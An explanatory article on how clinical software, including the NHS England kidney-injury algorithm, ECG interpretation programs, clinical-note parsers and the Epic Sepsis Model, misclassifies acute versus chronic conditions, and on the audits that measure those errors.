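In London, a nurse's question revealed that the summary was false. With kidney disease, a second blood test can often show whether the condition is new or long-standing, so researchers can check software's classifications against patients' later results.

The test measures creatinine, a waste product that muscles release into the blood and healthy kidneys remove. When the kidneys filter less, creatinine builds up. In acute kidney injury (AKI), it builds up over hours or days, often during another illness such as a severe infection. Chronic kidney disease (CKD) lasts for at least three months and often for life. Either condition can cause a result of 180 micromoles per litre (µmol/L), which is well above the normal range for adults, and some patients have both.

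An acute kidney injury (AKI) needs attention the same day, because the cause may be a drug, dehydration, an infection or a blockage that doctors can treat. In a patient safety alert about AKI, NHS England (2014) described a patient who became unwell over a weekend, during which staff gave drugs that are unsafe in kidney failure. Blood taken late on Sunday night showed AKI, but nobody recognised it until midway through the next day. The patient was unconscious or in shock on reaching intensive care.

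KDIGO (2024), an international body that writes kidney guidelines, tells clinicians not to assume that a single abnormal result means chronic disease, because a recent acute injury could explain it. To prove that the disease is chronic, they need evidence that it has lasted at least three months. This can come from earlier blood or urine tests, scans showing shrunken kidneys, scarring in a tissue sample, the patient's medical history, or repeat tests continued past three months.

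### The NHS England algorithm

Under the 2014 alert, English hospital trusts with laboratories had to install a standard algorithm for detecting AKI by March 2015. Some hospitals already had detection systems, but their criteria differed, so one system could flag a patient whom another would miss.

The algorithm runs in the laboratory's software and compares each new creatinine result with the patient's earlier ones. It reports possible acute kidney injury if the new result meets any of three criteria.

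| Criterion | Earlier results used | Baseline | Change required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 to 365 days old | Median | New result at least 1.5 times the baseline |
| 2 | Up to 7 days old | Lowest | New result at least 1.5 times the baseline |
| 3 | Up to 48 hours old | Lowest | New result more than 26 µmol/L above the baseline |

The short windows suit patients in hospital, who have frequent blood tests. The long one covers people who arrive already ill and whose last test was months ago. Johnson, Hounkpatin and colleagues (2017), who rebuilt the algorithm in *Using a linked database for epidemiology across the primary and secondary care divide*, explain what happens when a patient has results in both the 7-day and the 8-to-365-day windows. The software divides the new result by each baseline and uses the higher ratio, which also determines the stage:

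- **Stage 1:** a ratio of at least 1.5 but below 2, or a lower ratio with a rise of more than 26 µmol/L within 48 hours
- **Stage 2:** a ratio of at least 2 but below 3
- **Stage 3:** a ratio of at least 3, or a ratio of at least 1.5 with a new result above 354 µmol/L

If the new result is above the laboratory's normal range and the patient has no earlier result from the past 365 days, the algorithm does not assign a stage. Instead, the laboratory adds a comment. The UK Renal Registry's *Acute Kidney Injury Warning Algorithm Best Practice Guidance* (2014), revised in 2024, suggests the wording "creatinine high. ?AKI ?CKD, consider early repeat".

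The algorithm only detects possible AKI. NHS England (2014), in its answers to hospitals' questions, left each hospital to decide how to tell clinicians. At a minimum, the AKI stage appears among the patient's test results, where somebody has to look for it, but a hospital can add an on-screen alert or a phone call.

### Three patients with the same result

In this invented example, three adults each have a creatinine of 180 µmol/L today. None has had a test in the past week, so only the median of older results can serve as a baseline.

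| Patient | Results from some weeks ago (µmol/L) | Baseline | Ratio | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 95, 170 | 95 | 1.89 | Stage 1 alert |
| B | 150, 160, 170 | 160 | 1.13 | No alert |
| C | None within a year | None | None | "?AKI?CKD" warning |

The software's output for Patient A depends heavily on the choice of baseline. With the lowest earlier result, 90, the ratio would be 2 and the alert would be stage 2. With the mean, 118, the ratio would be 1.52, just enough for stage 1. If 170 was the most recent earlier result and the software used it, the ratio would be 1.06 and no alert would appear. The median works well here because one unusual value barely moves it. But the stage 1 alert does not show when kidney function worsened, and most of the rise may have happened weeks ago.

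Patient B may have stable CKD, in which case the lack of an alert is correct. But suppose that B's creatinine was 90 two years ago and that an infection six weeks ago damaged the kidneys, which have not recovered. All three earlier results then come from the same acute injury. Today's result would be stage 2 compared with the 90, but the algorithm ignores results older than a year. Laboratories do not report a stage when the algorithm finds no AKI, so the doctor sees only four similarly high creatinine results, and the acute injury looks like chronic disease (an acute-chronic error).

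By KDIGO's standard, a few weeks of high results cannot prove that B's disease is chronic. KDIGO uses the term acute kidney disease for problems that have lasted less than three months, whether or not they began as suddenly as AKI. The draft update described on KDIGO's *acute kidney injury* page covers AKI and acute kidney disease in one framework, but the NHS algorithm has no category for acute kidney disease.

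Patient C gets a clearer warning than B because the algorithm reports uncertainty only when the baseline is missing. It cannot detect a misleading baseline. It also gives no warning when a patient has no earlier results and today's creatinine is within the normal range. A small woman whose creatinine has risen from 45 to 80 may have lost much of her kidney function, but without the 45 on record, her result looks normal.

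### Other ways to get the wrong baseline

The UK Renal Registry lists several causes of false alerts. A blood sample taken from an arm with a drip can give a falsely low creatinine result, and any normal result in the next week may then look like a sharp rise. Some laboratory systems store a failed measurement as zero, which can distort the baseline. A patient with two separate records may appear to have no earlier results.

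The 48-hour criterion can also misclassify stable CKD as AKI. A rise from 300 to 327 µmol/L is only 9% but is enough to trigger a stage 1 alert. The Registry warns that creatinine in people with stable CKD may vary by more than 26 µmol/L without new injury.

Laboratories sometimes implement the algorithm differently. *Consistency of alerts generated by, and implementation of, the NHS England acute kidney injury detection algorithm* compared alerts from 29 English laboratories with alerts researchers recalculated from the same patients' results. Agreement was almost perfect overall but poor at three laboratories, which appeared to have issued alerts for many results that did not meet the criteria. Agreement was also lower for patients with the highest baselines, possibly because laboratories suppress alerts from kidney units so that people on dialysis do not trigger them. Suppression prevents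 false alerts but can hide an acute injury in someone who already has CKD.

### Two Scottish audits

Sawhney, Fluck and colleagues (2015), in *Acute kidney injury*, applied the algorithm to blood tests from 2003 in Grampian, a region of Scotland where one laboratory service handled every sample. Their main analysis covered 29,729 adults with at least one result indicating reduced kidney function. The reference standard was a hospital discharge code for acute kidney failure. The researchers had to replace the 48-hour window with two days because many samples had no recorded time.

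The algorithm found 300 of the 329 patients with a coded diagnosis, a sensitivity of 91.2%. Only one of the 29 it missed had diabetes, compared with 47 of the 300 it found, and heart disease was also less common among the missed patients. The researchers suggest that these patients had less regular follow-up and therefore fewer earlier results. Comparing each result only with those from the previous week, as one trial of kidney alerts did, would have found 74.2% of the patients.

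The researchers then added three wider criteria, which used the most recent result from the past three years, the lowest result from 8 to 365 days earlier, and the lowest result in the 30 days after the test. With all six criteria, the algorithm found 318 of the 329 coded cases (96.7%), but it flagged 7,106 patients instead of 4,373. It flagged 2,733 more patients to find 18 more coded cases, or about 152 for each. The other 2,715 may not all have been false positives, because some may have had AKI that was not coded. A hospital could not achieve the 96.7% in practice, because the last criterion relies on a later fall in creatinine, which is not known when the alert is issued. Adding only this criterion to the original three reduced the number of missed cases from 29 to 16.

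Discharge codes are a flawed reference standard for acute-chronic errors because they identify patients whose doctors recognised the acute injury. If the doctors also mistook an acute injury for chronic disease, the patient probably got no AKI code, and the audit could not count the algorithm's failure to flag the injury as a miss. The true sensitivity may therefore be lower than 91.2%. Codes also leave out many real cases, so the researchers did not calculate a false-positive rate.

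Sawhney, Marks and colleagues (2015), in *Maximising Acute Kidney Injury Alerts*, used a stronger reference standard, the diagnosis of a nephrologist (a kidney specialist) who had already reviewed the patients' case notes. The 4,464 patients came from the same region and had a high creatinine in the first half of 2003. The study compared the nephrologist's diagnosis with the NHS algorithm and with a simpler rule that used only the lowest result from 8 to 365 days earlier.

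| Diagnosis from case notes | Patients | Flagged by NHS algorithm | Flagged by simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKI | 525 | 475 (90.5%) | 462 (88.0%) |
| Mild AKI | 449 | 325 (72.4%) | 349 (77.7%) |
| CKD without AKI | 2,185 | 305 (14.0%) | 448 (20.5%) |
| Uncertain | 1,305 | 445 (34.1%) | 536 (41.1%) |

The NHS algorithm failed to flag 50 patients with AKI and flagged 305 with CKD alone, who made up about a fifth of everyone flagged. The simpler rule missed more AKI and flagged more CKD, because the lowest of many results is often unusually low for that patient. Limiting alerts to stages 2 and 3 would have cut the share of CKD patients flagged to 2.1%, but two-thirds of the patients with AKI would have had a delayed alert or none.

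The reviewers could not classify 1,305 patients (29%), because these patients had too few blood tests or had died before anyone could see whether their creatinine would fall. If specialists with the full notes cannot tell acute from chronic this often, software that has only the blood results should sometimes label a case as undetermined.

The two audits cover the same region and year and must share many patients, so they do not independently confirm each other. The case-note diagnoses used as the reference standard also relied on changes in creatinine, so they and the algorithm could both miss an injury that the blood tests did not show.

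### What happened after the uncertain warnings

The first Scottish audit counted 13,064 blood tests that would have led to the uncertain warning but did not follow them up. In *Distinguishing AKI from CKD*, Wong, Casula and colleagues (2026) followed up such tests for adults whose blood the University Hospitals of Leicester tested in 2019. That year 9,805 patients had an AKI alert and 3,464 had a "?AKI?CKD" warning.

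The researchers classified each warning by the patient's next creatinine results. A patient had probable AKI if a new test within 14 days triggered an AKI alert, or if creatinine rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 within 90 days. A patient whose later results stayed within that factor had probable CKD. By these definitions, 8.5% had probable AKI and 59.4% probable CKD. The other 32.0% had no further creatinine test within a year.

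Missing records from other laboratories did not seem to explain most of the warnings. When the researchers extended the search for a baseline from 365 to 426 days, at least 98% of patients stayed in the same category. Only 5% had an AKI alert on record from another laboratory. The researchers conclude that the high result was probably most patients' first creatinine test, but this is less certain than the 5% suggests, because a patient with a normal result elsewhere might have no alert there.

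Many adults, especially young adults, have no usable creatinine baseline. Of the 642,337 adults in Johnson and colleagues' Hampshire study, only 27.4% had at least two creatinine results, the minimum for detecting AKI. The share was 7.5% at ages 18 to 24 and 65.2% at ages 75 to 84.

### The cost of calling every uncertain case chronic

Labeling every uncertain result "chronic" would have been right about 87% of the time among the Leicester patients who had another test, because probable CKD was seven times as common as probable AKI. The error rate would have depended heavily on where the patient was.

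| Where the patient was | Patients | Probable AKI | Probable CKD | No further test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In hospital at the time of the warning | 573 | 165 (29%) | 312 (54%) | 96 (17%) |
| Out of hospital for at least 14 days afterwards | 2,558 | 59 (2%) | About 1,535 (60%) | About 970 (38%) |

Among patients in hospital, the label would have been wrong in at least 165 cases, or 35% of those with another test. Among those who stayed out of hospital, it would have been wrong in 59, or about 4% of those with another test. The remaining 333 patients were apparently admitted within two weeks of the warning. Judging by the published percentages, roughly 70 of them had probable AKI.

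Labelling every uncertain result "acute" would instead have given a false AKI label to at least 312 inpatients with probable CKD and about 1,535 people outside hospital. Urgently reviewing that many people could overwhelm a clinic and cause alert fatigue.

The harm from a false "chronic" label depends on what the doctor does next. A doctor who believes the label may see no reason to repeat the test soon or to stop a drug that can damage the kidneys. After a year, 72% of patients with probable AKI were alive, compared with 88% of those with probable CKD, and most of the extra deaths came in the first 90 days. These figures reflect how ill the patients were, but they can't be used to estimate how many deaths a wrong label would have caused, because many patients had other serious illnesses and none had been given the label.

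The count of 165 is probably too low. Suppose patient C in the earlier example had an acute injury and partly recovered, with creatinine falling from 180 to 130 µmol/L. Because 180 is only 1.4 times 130, the study would class C as having probable CKD. It would also do so if the injury caused permanent damage and creatinine stayed at 180. About two-thirds of the probable CKD group had their repeat test within 90 days, too soon to prove chronic disease by KDIGO's standard. Some errors may be in the opposite direction, since Wong and colleagues accept that part of the probable AKI group could have had underlying CKD.

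### Estimating the missing baseline

Software can also fill the gap with an estimate. A common method assumes that the patient's kidneys used to filter 75 millilitres a minute, adjusted for body size, and works out what creatinine would have gone with that rate. For a man, the widely used MDRD equation is:

filtration rate = 175 × (creatinine ÷ 88.4)^−1.154 × age^−0.203

If patient C is a man of 70, setting the rate to 75 gives a baseline of about 87 µmol/L. Today's 180 is about 2.1 times that, so the software would report stage 2 AKI, which would be wrong if C's creatinine has been 180 for years. The estimate is based on the assumption of fairly healthy kidneys beforehand, so it tends to make CKD look acute.

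In a young person, the same method can make the opposite error and miss AKI. It estimates a baseline of about 105 µmol/L for a man of 25. If his real baseline was 70 and an infection has raised his creatinine to 120, the true ratio is 1.7 and he has stage 1 AKI. The estimated ratio is only 1.1, so the software misses it. Wong and colleagues cite a study of young patients with infections in Southeast Asia in which this method missed more than half of AKI cases.

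Better equations might reduce both errors. Bjornstad, Acharjee and colleagues report in *Acute Kidney Injury Diagnostic Accuracy and Implications of Different Baseline Creatinine Equations* that up to 75% of children in hospital have no known baseline, and they tested new equations for estimating one. But the equations were derived from children without kidney disease, so they would probably underestimate the baseline of a child with undiagnosed CKD.

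An estimated baseline may be good enough for counting cases in a large group, where some errors cancel out, but on a ward, errors in other patients' results do not make up for an error in one patient's. A doctor who sees "stage 2" may also have no way of knowing that the baseline came from an equation.

### The case for declining to classify

Wong and colleagues argue that the NHS algorithm is right to report uncertainty instead of estimating a baseline. Fewer than one in ten of the Leicester warnings turned out to be probable AKI, so treating them all as acute would mostly have mislabelled people with CKD. The algorithm identified 40% of the probable AKI cases within two weeks, once it had a second test to compare. Patients with probable AKI survived about as often as those with a stage 1 alert, and more often than those with stage 2 or 3. The researchers conclude that few cases of AKI went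 undetected and that the algorithm does not need to change because of them.

This supports the uncertain warning as a description of the evidence, but is weaker support for its ability to protect patients. The study did not compare Leicester with a hospital that estimated baselines, so it cannot show which approach leads to better care. Similar survival to stage 1 also does not mean that the missed cases were harmless, since 28% of patients in both groups died within a year.

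The warning is useful only if somebody repeats the test, which did not happen for nearly a third of patients. It is unclear from the study whether the doctor judged another test unnecessary, the patient did not attend, or the warning went unread. Patients without another test had a one-year survival of 89%, about the same as those with probable CKD, which suggests that few had an unrecognised acute injury. Wong and colleagues are more concerned that some had undiagnosed CKD and missed the chance to slow it with treatment.

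It is harder to explain why 96 inpatients had no further test, because more than a third of the inpatients who were retested had probable AKI. The Registry suggests the same comment for hospital wards and general practices, although probable AKI was about twelve times as common among the Leicester inpatients as among patients who stayed out of hospital. A hospital could keep the uncertain label but ask for a repeat test within a day for anyone on a ward, which would also give the algorithm a baseline.

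## Checks against expert readings: heart tracings, scans and clinical notes

Heart tracings, scans and written notes need more interpretation than a creatinine result, so researchers usually judge software against an expert's reading. But experts disagree, and a reading can be right about the disease but wrong about how long it has been present.

### How a program dates a heart attack

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest and limbs. In a heart attack, or myocardial infarction, a coronary artery becomes blocked and the muscle it supplies begins to die. The dead area is called an infarct. *ECG Cases 25 Late STEMI How Acute Is the Coronary Occlusion* (McLaren, 2021), a set of teaching cases for emergency doctors, describes how the tracing typically changes if the artery stays blocked. First, the T wave at the end of each heartbeat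 grows, and the ST segment, which comes just before the T wave, rises. Then a downward dip called a Q wave appears near the start of the beat. Later the T wave turns upside down and the ST segment comes back down. The Q wave often remains for years, so it is the main sign of an old heart attack.

Most modern ECG machines print an interpretation. Welch Allyn's *VERITAS with Adult and Pediatric Resting ECG Interpretation* (2019), a manufacturer's guide for physicians, sets out the rules for one such program. To detect an infarct, the program measures the width of the Q wave in milliseconds (ms). It then adds 1 ms for every 30 microvolts (µV) of the wave's depth, subtracts 1 ms for every 120 µV of height in the upward spike that follows, and makes further corrections, including for age and sex. The program usually reports a result of 30 to 34 ms as a "possible" infarct, 35 to 39 ms as a "probable"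 one, and 40 ms or more as an infarct with no qualifier.

The program then estimates the infarct's age from the ST segment and T wave. It uses chest electrodes V3 and V4 for the front wall of the heart.

| Printed age | ST segment | T wave |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly acute | More than 200 µV high in V3 and V4 | Not inverted in either |
| Probably recent | More than 50 µV high in V3 or V4 | Inverted in V3 or V4 |
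| Probably old | Below 30 µV in V3 and V4 | Not inverted in either |
| Of indeterminate age | Any other combination | Any other combination |

In a hypothetical example, a woman with chest pain has an adjusted Q wave of 40 ms in V3 and V4. Her ST segment is elevated by 160 µV in both, and her T waves are upright. The ST elevation is too low for "possibly acute" and too high for "probably old", and "probably recent" requires an inverted T wave. The program therefore prints "anterior infarct, of indeterminate age". But 160 µV exceeds the American guideline thresholds for an acute heart attack in a woman, 150 µV in V3 and 100 µV in V4. The program's separate test for acute injury might still print a warning, but if it doesn't, a hurried doctor could take "indeterminate" to mean old.

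ZOLL's *Inovise 12L Interpretive Algorithm Physician's Guide* (2019) describes a program that prints "age undetermined" when the Q wave and related changes are prominent but the ST and T wave changes are modest or gone. ZOLL uses this cautious wording for chronic infarcts because software has difficulty distinguishing an infarct that is three to five days old from one that is more than two weeks old. The label can therefore apply to an infarct that is days or years old, or even one that is only hours old if the Q wave forms early and the ST segment rises only a little.

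### Q waves that are not old

Doctors make the same mistake. According to McLaren, about a quarter of patients whose tracings meet the standard criteria for an acute heart attack do not receive emergency treatment to reopen the artery, and one of the main reasons is that doctors assume a Q wave means the damage is complete. He describes a patient of about 80 who had two days of worsening breathlessness and no previous heart attack. The hospital admitted the patient with a "missed" heart attack because of the Q waves. The next day the tracing changed again, and an angiogram (an X-ray of the arteries) showed that one artery was completely blocked.

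The opposite error occurred in another case, a patient of about 70 with a previous heart attack and three hours of upper abdominal pain. The hospital called in the emergency team to reopen an artery, but the tracing turned out to resemble an earlier one, the blood test for heart damage was negative, and no artery was blocked.

An earlier tracing provides a baseline, as an earlier creatinine result does for the kidneys. Emergency Medicine Cases' *Missed Ischemia Never Trust The ECG Computer Interpretation* attributes some missed heart attacks to software that interprets each tracing in isolation. Some programs compare successive tracings, but Welch Allyn's rules for dating an infarct use only the current one. Without an earlier tracing, doctors can divide the height of the T wave by that of the QRS complex, the main spike before it. A ratio above 0.36 in any of the electrodes V1 to V4 suggests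 an acute infarct of the heart's front wall. A lower ratio does not prove that the infarct is old, because the T wave also shrinks over the first few days.

McLaren (2023) describes a case in which the software, two emergency physicians and a cardiologist all missed a blocked artery in a patient with a new Q wave. A normal upward spike later replaced the Q wave, which showed that an old scar had not caused it. Even after an angiogram showed the complete blockage, the discharge diagnosis remained a type of heart attack that doctors usually treat less urgently. As in the first Scottish kidney audit, a reference standard based on discharge diagnoses would have hidden the error.

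### Three studies of misread tracings

Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025) tested one manufacturer's device on adults in Poland with various heart complaints in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*. Specially trained medical students read the tracings first, then two cardiologists checked the readings without seeing the software's interpretation and settled disagreements by consensus. By this standard, the software misread 208 of 527 tracings (39.5%), although the study enrolled only 526 patients. The error rate was 46% in people aged 60 or over and 32% in younger people.

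The researchers classified the errors in 193 of the misread tracings. The software missed an abnormality in 112 and reported a nonexistent one in 111, so at least 30 tracings contained both kinds of error.

| Type of finding | Tracings with a missed finding | Tracings with an invented finding |
|---|---|---|
| Poor blood supply or infarction | 43 | 31 |
| Electrical conduction | 28 | 42 |
| Heart rhythm | 33 | 41 |
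| Enlarged heart chambers | 18 | 4 |
| Other | 3 | 4 |

The 43 tracings in the first row are 22% of the 193 misread tracings. The study's discussion describes this figure as the share of patients with poor blood supply whom the software missed, but calculating that share would require the total number of patients with the condition.

Katoh, Yashima and colleagues (2021) reported a far lower error rate in Japan. Their paper, *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, covered 50,000 consecutive tracings from medical check-ups. Experts judged the automated diagnosis inappropriate in 1,108 (2.2%), but most people at a check-up are healthy. The most common error, at 29.3% of the 1,108, was reporting a heart attack that had not happened. Another 13.6% were missed ST or T wave changes that could have indicated heart disease.

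Katoh and colleagues also collected tracings from other clinics and sorted all 1,524 examples into six patterns:

- **Over-diagnosis:** the software told a healthy man of 37 that he had an acute heart attack.
- **Under-diagnosis:** it missed an irregular rhythm, atrial fibrillation, in a man of 71, who was then told to come back in a year.
- **Inaccurate measurement:** it misjudged where a wave began or ended.
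- **Inadequate diagnostic rules:** it reported a mild conduction delay in a woman of 50 whose heart was beating 35 times a minute and who needed a pacemaker.
- **Inappropriate wording:** it printed the name of a syndrome that carries a risk of sudden death because of a slight change in the tracing.
- **Other:** it drew attention to findings of little importance.

The patterns overlap because the first two describe the result of an error and the next two describe its cause. For example, a mismeasured wave can lead to an over-diagnosis.

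In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) also recorded what doctors did with the wrong readings. Atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter are abnormal heart rhythms that can cause strokes, and doctors often prescribe anticoagulants, drugs that reduce clotting, to prevent strokes. The researchers reviewed tracings from 988 patients at Swedish primary care centres whose software reading mentioned either rhythm. The reading was wrong for 89 patients (9%). The error rate was 7% for fibrillation readings and 34% for flutter readings. Errors often occurred because extra heartbeats had made a normal rhythm irregular.

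The primary care doctor's interpretation was available for 77 of the 89 patients. The doctor had corrected the software in 41 cases and accepted its error in 36 (47%). Twelve patients started an anticoagulant they did not need. None had a major bleed on record, and five of the twelve received a correct diagnosis at follow-up or from the regional anticoagulation service.

The study included only tracings that the software had labelled with one of these rhythms, so the researchers could not count cases the software missed. They also looked up the doctors' decisions only when the software was wrong, so they could not count correct readings that doctors rejected.

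None of the three studies counted acute-chronic errors. Kraik and colleagues put signs of old heart attacks in the same category as signs of current poor blood supply, Katoh and colleagues had no category for an infarct given the wrong age, and the Swedish study was about heart rhythm. Welch Allyn's evaluation of its own program did not count these errors either. Judged against a doctor's reading, the program found 68 of 81 infarcts of the heart's lower wall and 52 of 72 elsewhere, but these figures combine infarcts of every age, so a program could print "probably old" on an acute infarct and still be scored as correct.

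### How reliable the experts are

In *Diagnostic value of the electrocardiogram in the assessment of prior myocardial infarction* (Lobeek, Badings and colleagues, 2020), two cardiologists independently examined tracings from 974 Dutch patients for signs of an old heart attack. They disagreed about 170 (17.5%), and a third cardiologist decided those cases. The researchers then compared the final readings with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which can show scars in the heart muscle.

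| Cardiologists' reading | Scar on MRI | No scar on MRI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old heart attack | 78 | 101 | 179 |
| No old heart attack | 127 | 668 | 795 |
| Total | 205 | 769 | 974 |

The cardiologists found 38% of the old heart attacks, and more than half of the ones they reported were false positives. Software that agreed with them on every tracing would get a perfect score in an audit like the Polish one but would miss 127 of the 205 scars. The study excluded patients whose tracings showed an acute heart attack, so it did not test whether cardiologists can tell new heart attacks from old ones.

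Some heart attacks leave no sign on the first ECG, so neither software nor a specialist can detect them from that tracing. GE Healthcare (2022) cites a study of 391,208 patients with an acute heart attack in which the first emergency tracing was normal in 30,759, or about 8%.

Some emergency doctors therefore want researchers to use a different reference standard. Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, which specialises in missed heart attacks, argues that a cardiologist's reading is a very poor standard and that studies should use angiograms and blood tests to determine whether an artery was blocked. These tests are better evidence, but patients with a normal tracing seldom have an angiogram, so a study limited to patients who had one would leave out most of those the software had cleared.

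### Telling new from old on a scan

After a heart attack, the injured muscle swells with fluid, which appears bright on one type of MRI image and fades over the following months, so scans can help show an infarct's age. *A simple visual algorithm incorporating the components of a routine CMR study* (2013) tested how well such signs distinguish infarcts less than a month old from older ones. It used 221 scans from 117 patients whose heart attacks had known dates, so the reference standard did not depend on anyone's reading.

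| Sign of a recent infarct | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, swollen muscle | 88% | 66% |
| Blocked small vessels or a thickened heart wall | 73% | 97% |

Readers who relied on swelling alone mistook about a third of the older infarcts for recent ones. With the second pair of signs, they rarely mistook an old infarct for a new one but missed about a quarter of the recent ones. A rule that also compared the size of the swollen area with the size of the infarct raised sensitivity to 92%, because the swelling shrinks before the infarct does. Readers judged these signs by eye, but the overlap between new and old infarcts would also affect software that measured them.

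Software that detects bleeding in the brain faces a similar difficulty. On a computed tomography (CT) scan, fresh blood usually looks brighter than brain tissue, then fades over the following weeks and eventually looks darker. A program that relies on brightness can miss an older bleed, or misdate a fresh one if the patient is severely anaemic and the blood looks darker than usual. The clues to a fracture's age are the sharpness of the broken edges and signs of healing. If a program only marks where the bone is broken, a doctor may assume that an old fracture explains the patient's current pain.

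High accuracy in finding bleeds or fractures is therefore weak evidence that a system can date them. To measure how often a system confuses acute and chronic findings, a study needs a reference standard that records each finding's age, preferably from a known date of injury or an earlier scan.

### Current, past, possible or somebody else's

In clinical notes, the words around a condition show whether the patient has it now. ConText, an algorithm that Chapman and colleagues introduced in 2007, classifies conditions using lists of trigger phrases. It treats a condition as present, recent and the patient's own unless a trigger indicates otherwise. Each trigger applies to the words before or after it, up to the end of the sentence or a word that ends its scope.

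Take the invented sentence "Patient with a history of stroke presents with chest pain, and his father had diabetes."

1. "History of" is a trigger for past conditions, so the algorithm marks the stroke as historical.
2. "Presents" ends the reach of "history of". No other trigger applies to the chest pain, so it remains recent and the patient's own.
3. "Father" is a trigger for another person, so the algorithm does not assign the diabetes to the patient.

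In the sentence "Return if fever develops", the word "if" makes the fever hypothetical. Other triggers, such as "no" and "denies", mark a condition as absent.

The method depends on how doctors word their notes. A note might say "History of stroke, chest pain since breakfast". If no word on the list marks where "history of" stops applying, the algorithm labels the chest pain as historical too, which is an acute-chronic error. Doctors also write "a two-hour history of chest pain" for a new illness, so a rule that treats every "history of" as past would misclassify a current, urgent symptom.

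Language models do not need a list of triggers and can use the rest of the note, including "since breakfast", which may help with sentences the list does not cover. But hospital staff cannot correct a model's mistake by adding a word to a list, and the model can still confuse past with present, as in the neurology review's example. An evaluation that only checks whether a model found the word "stroke" would count that mistake as a success. To catch such mistakes, it would need to score the condition, its timing and the person affected separately.

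### Outdated problem lists

A patient's record usually contains a problem list, a running summary of diagnoses that doctors and software consult at later visits. Somebody has to remove or update an entry when the illness ends. Otherwise, last winter's pneumonia still looks current in summer, and a doctor may attribute a new cough to it. Software that reads the list may make the same mistake, even if it interprets every new note correctly.

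An entry can also be wrong from the start, like the false diabetes diagnosis in the London patient's record. Lindow and colleagues warn that a diagnosis tends to "stick" to a patient and affect later treatment. In the Dutch MRI study, 179 patients had ECGs that suggested an old heart attack. If doctors had added that diagnosis to all 179 problem lists, 101 of the entries (56%) would have been false by the MRI standard.

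Such an entry could hide a real emergency. When the patient next has chest pain and a new Q wave, the doctor may think the entry explains it. The entry may also seem to confirm the software's "age undetermined", although it came from the same kind of evidence. Recording the source and date of each diagnosis would show the doctor that this one rested on a single tracing. Lobeek and colleagues recommend at least considering an MRI when a suspected old heart attack would affect treatment.

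### Specialist overreading and delay

The usual safeguard against misread tracings is overreading, in which a physician checks the software's interpretation and corrects any errors. Welch Allyn and GE Healthcare both tell users that a physician must always review the result, partly because the software cannot take the patient's full history and symptoms into account.

Specialists may be better than general doctors at catching the software's errors. In the Swedish study, primary care doctors asked a cardiologist about nine of the wrong readings, and the cardiologist corrected all nine. But the number is small, and the doctors may have asked about tracings that already looked suspicious. Lindow and colleagues suggest that the anticoagulation service, which sees every patient in Sweden who starts anticoagulants, could have skilled readers check the tracing. This would catch false diagnoses before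 long-term treatment, but not atrial fibrillation that the software had missed, because those patients would never reach the service.

Waiting a day for a specialist may be acceptable before starting an anticoagulant, but it is dangerous when a coronary artery is blocked. Kraik and colleagues cite a guideline target of 10 minutes from the first ECG to a treatment decision. Emergency departments therefore ask their own physicians to look at new tracings immediately, which interrupts the physicians' work with other patients. Some researchers have proposed reducing these interruptions by delaying the review of tracings that the software labels normal. According to one study quoted in Dr. Smith's ECG Blog (2024), such tracings can "safely wait for physician interpretation" until the doctor sees the patient.

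In an editorial quoted in a 2023 post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, the blog's authors disagree. They accept that an average emergency physician might miss the few false "normal" readings, but they "would prefer to be interrupted" because nobody can catch one without seeing the tracing. They have also published 38 critically abnormal tracings that software labeled normal, most of them from patients with a blocked artery. Like the reports of malfunctioning alerts, these cases give no error rate.

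Small studies cannot settle the matter either. If researchers checked 1,000 "normal" tracings and found no missed heart attack, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a department that records 20,000 such tracings a year could miss 60. Whether that risk justifies interrupting emergency physicians 20,000 times a year depends on how many of the 60 they would recognise at a glance and how much sooner those patients would be treated.

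Better software could reduce the need for this choice. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms* (2025) examined 42 patients with a blocked or recently blocked artery who had at least one tracing that a conventional program called normal. A newer program, trained to recognise such blockages, flagged 34 of the 42 first tracings, including 29 of the 37 that the conventional program had called normal. The comparison favours the newer program because the researchers selected patients whose tracings the older one had misread. All 42 patients had the condition, so the study does not show how many false alarms the newer program would raise among healthy patients.

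## Checks of hospital prediction models against patient outcomes

A prediction model estimates whether a patient will become dangerously ill in the coming hours or days, whereas a tracing or scan shows something already in the body. Researchers therefore have to compare the model's scores with what happens later. This comparison is difficult because someone must define the outcome and because treatment can change it.

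Both difficulties affect research on the Epic Sepsis Model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in health care. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released the first version in 2018 and a redesigned one in 2022.

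### How a sepsis model is built and tested

No single test proves that a patient has sepsis, so developers need a rule to identify past cases in hospital records. Version 2 uses Sepsis-3, an international definition published in 2016. In the computerised form of this definition, a patient has sepsis if clinicians ordered a culture (a test for microbes) and gave antibiotics, and the patient's SOFA score rose by at least two points. The SOFA score rates dysfunction in each of six organ systems from 0 to 4.

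Dutta and colleagues describe how Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals around Boston, trained its own copy:

1. Epic fixed the model's structure and its inputs, which include age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments and drugs given.
2. The hospital group matched each input to the corresponding entry in its own records.
3. The software learned from about 250,000 adult visits in early 2023, each marked as sepsis or not.
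4. The finished model gave every adult in the hospitals a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

Version 1 multiplied each input by a fixed weight and added the results. Version 2 is a series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the trees before it.

The score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Each hospital must choose the score that triggers an alert. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 would have caught 82% of sepsis cases before they met the definition, but 21% of all visits reached that score and only 11% of those involved sepsis. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was 18. It caught 69% of cases, and about one in five flagged patients had sepsis.

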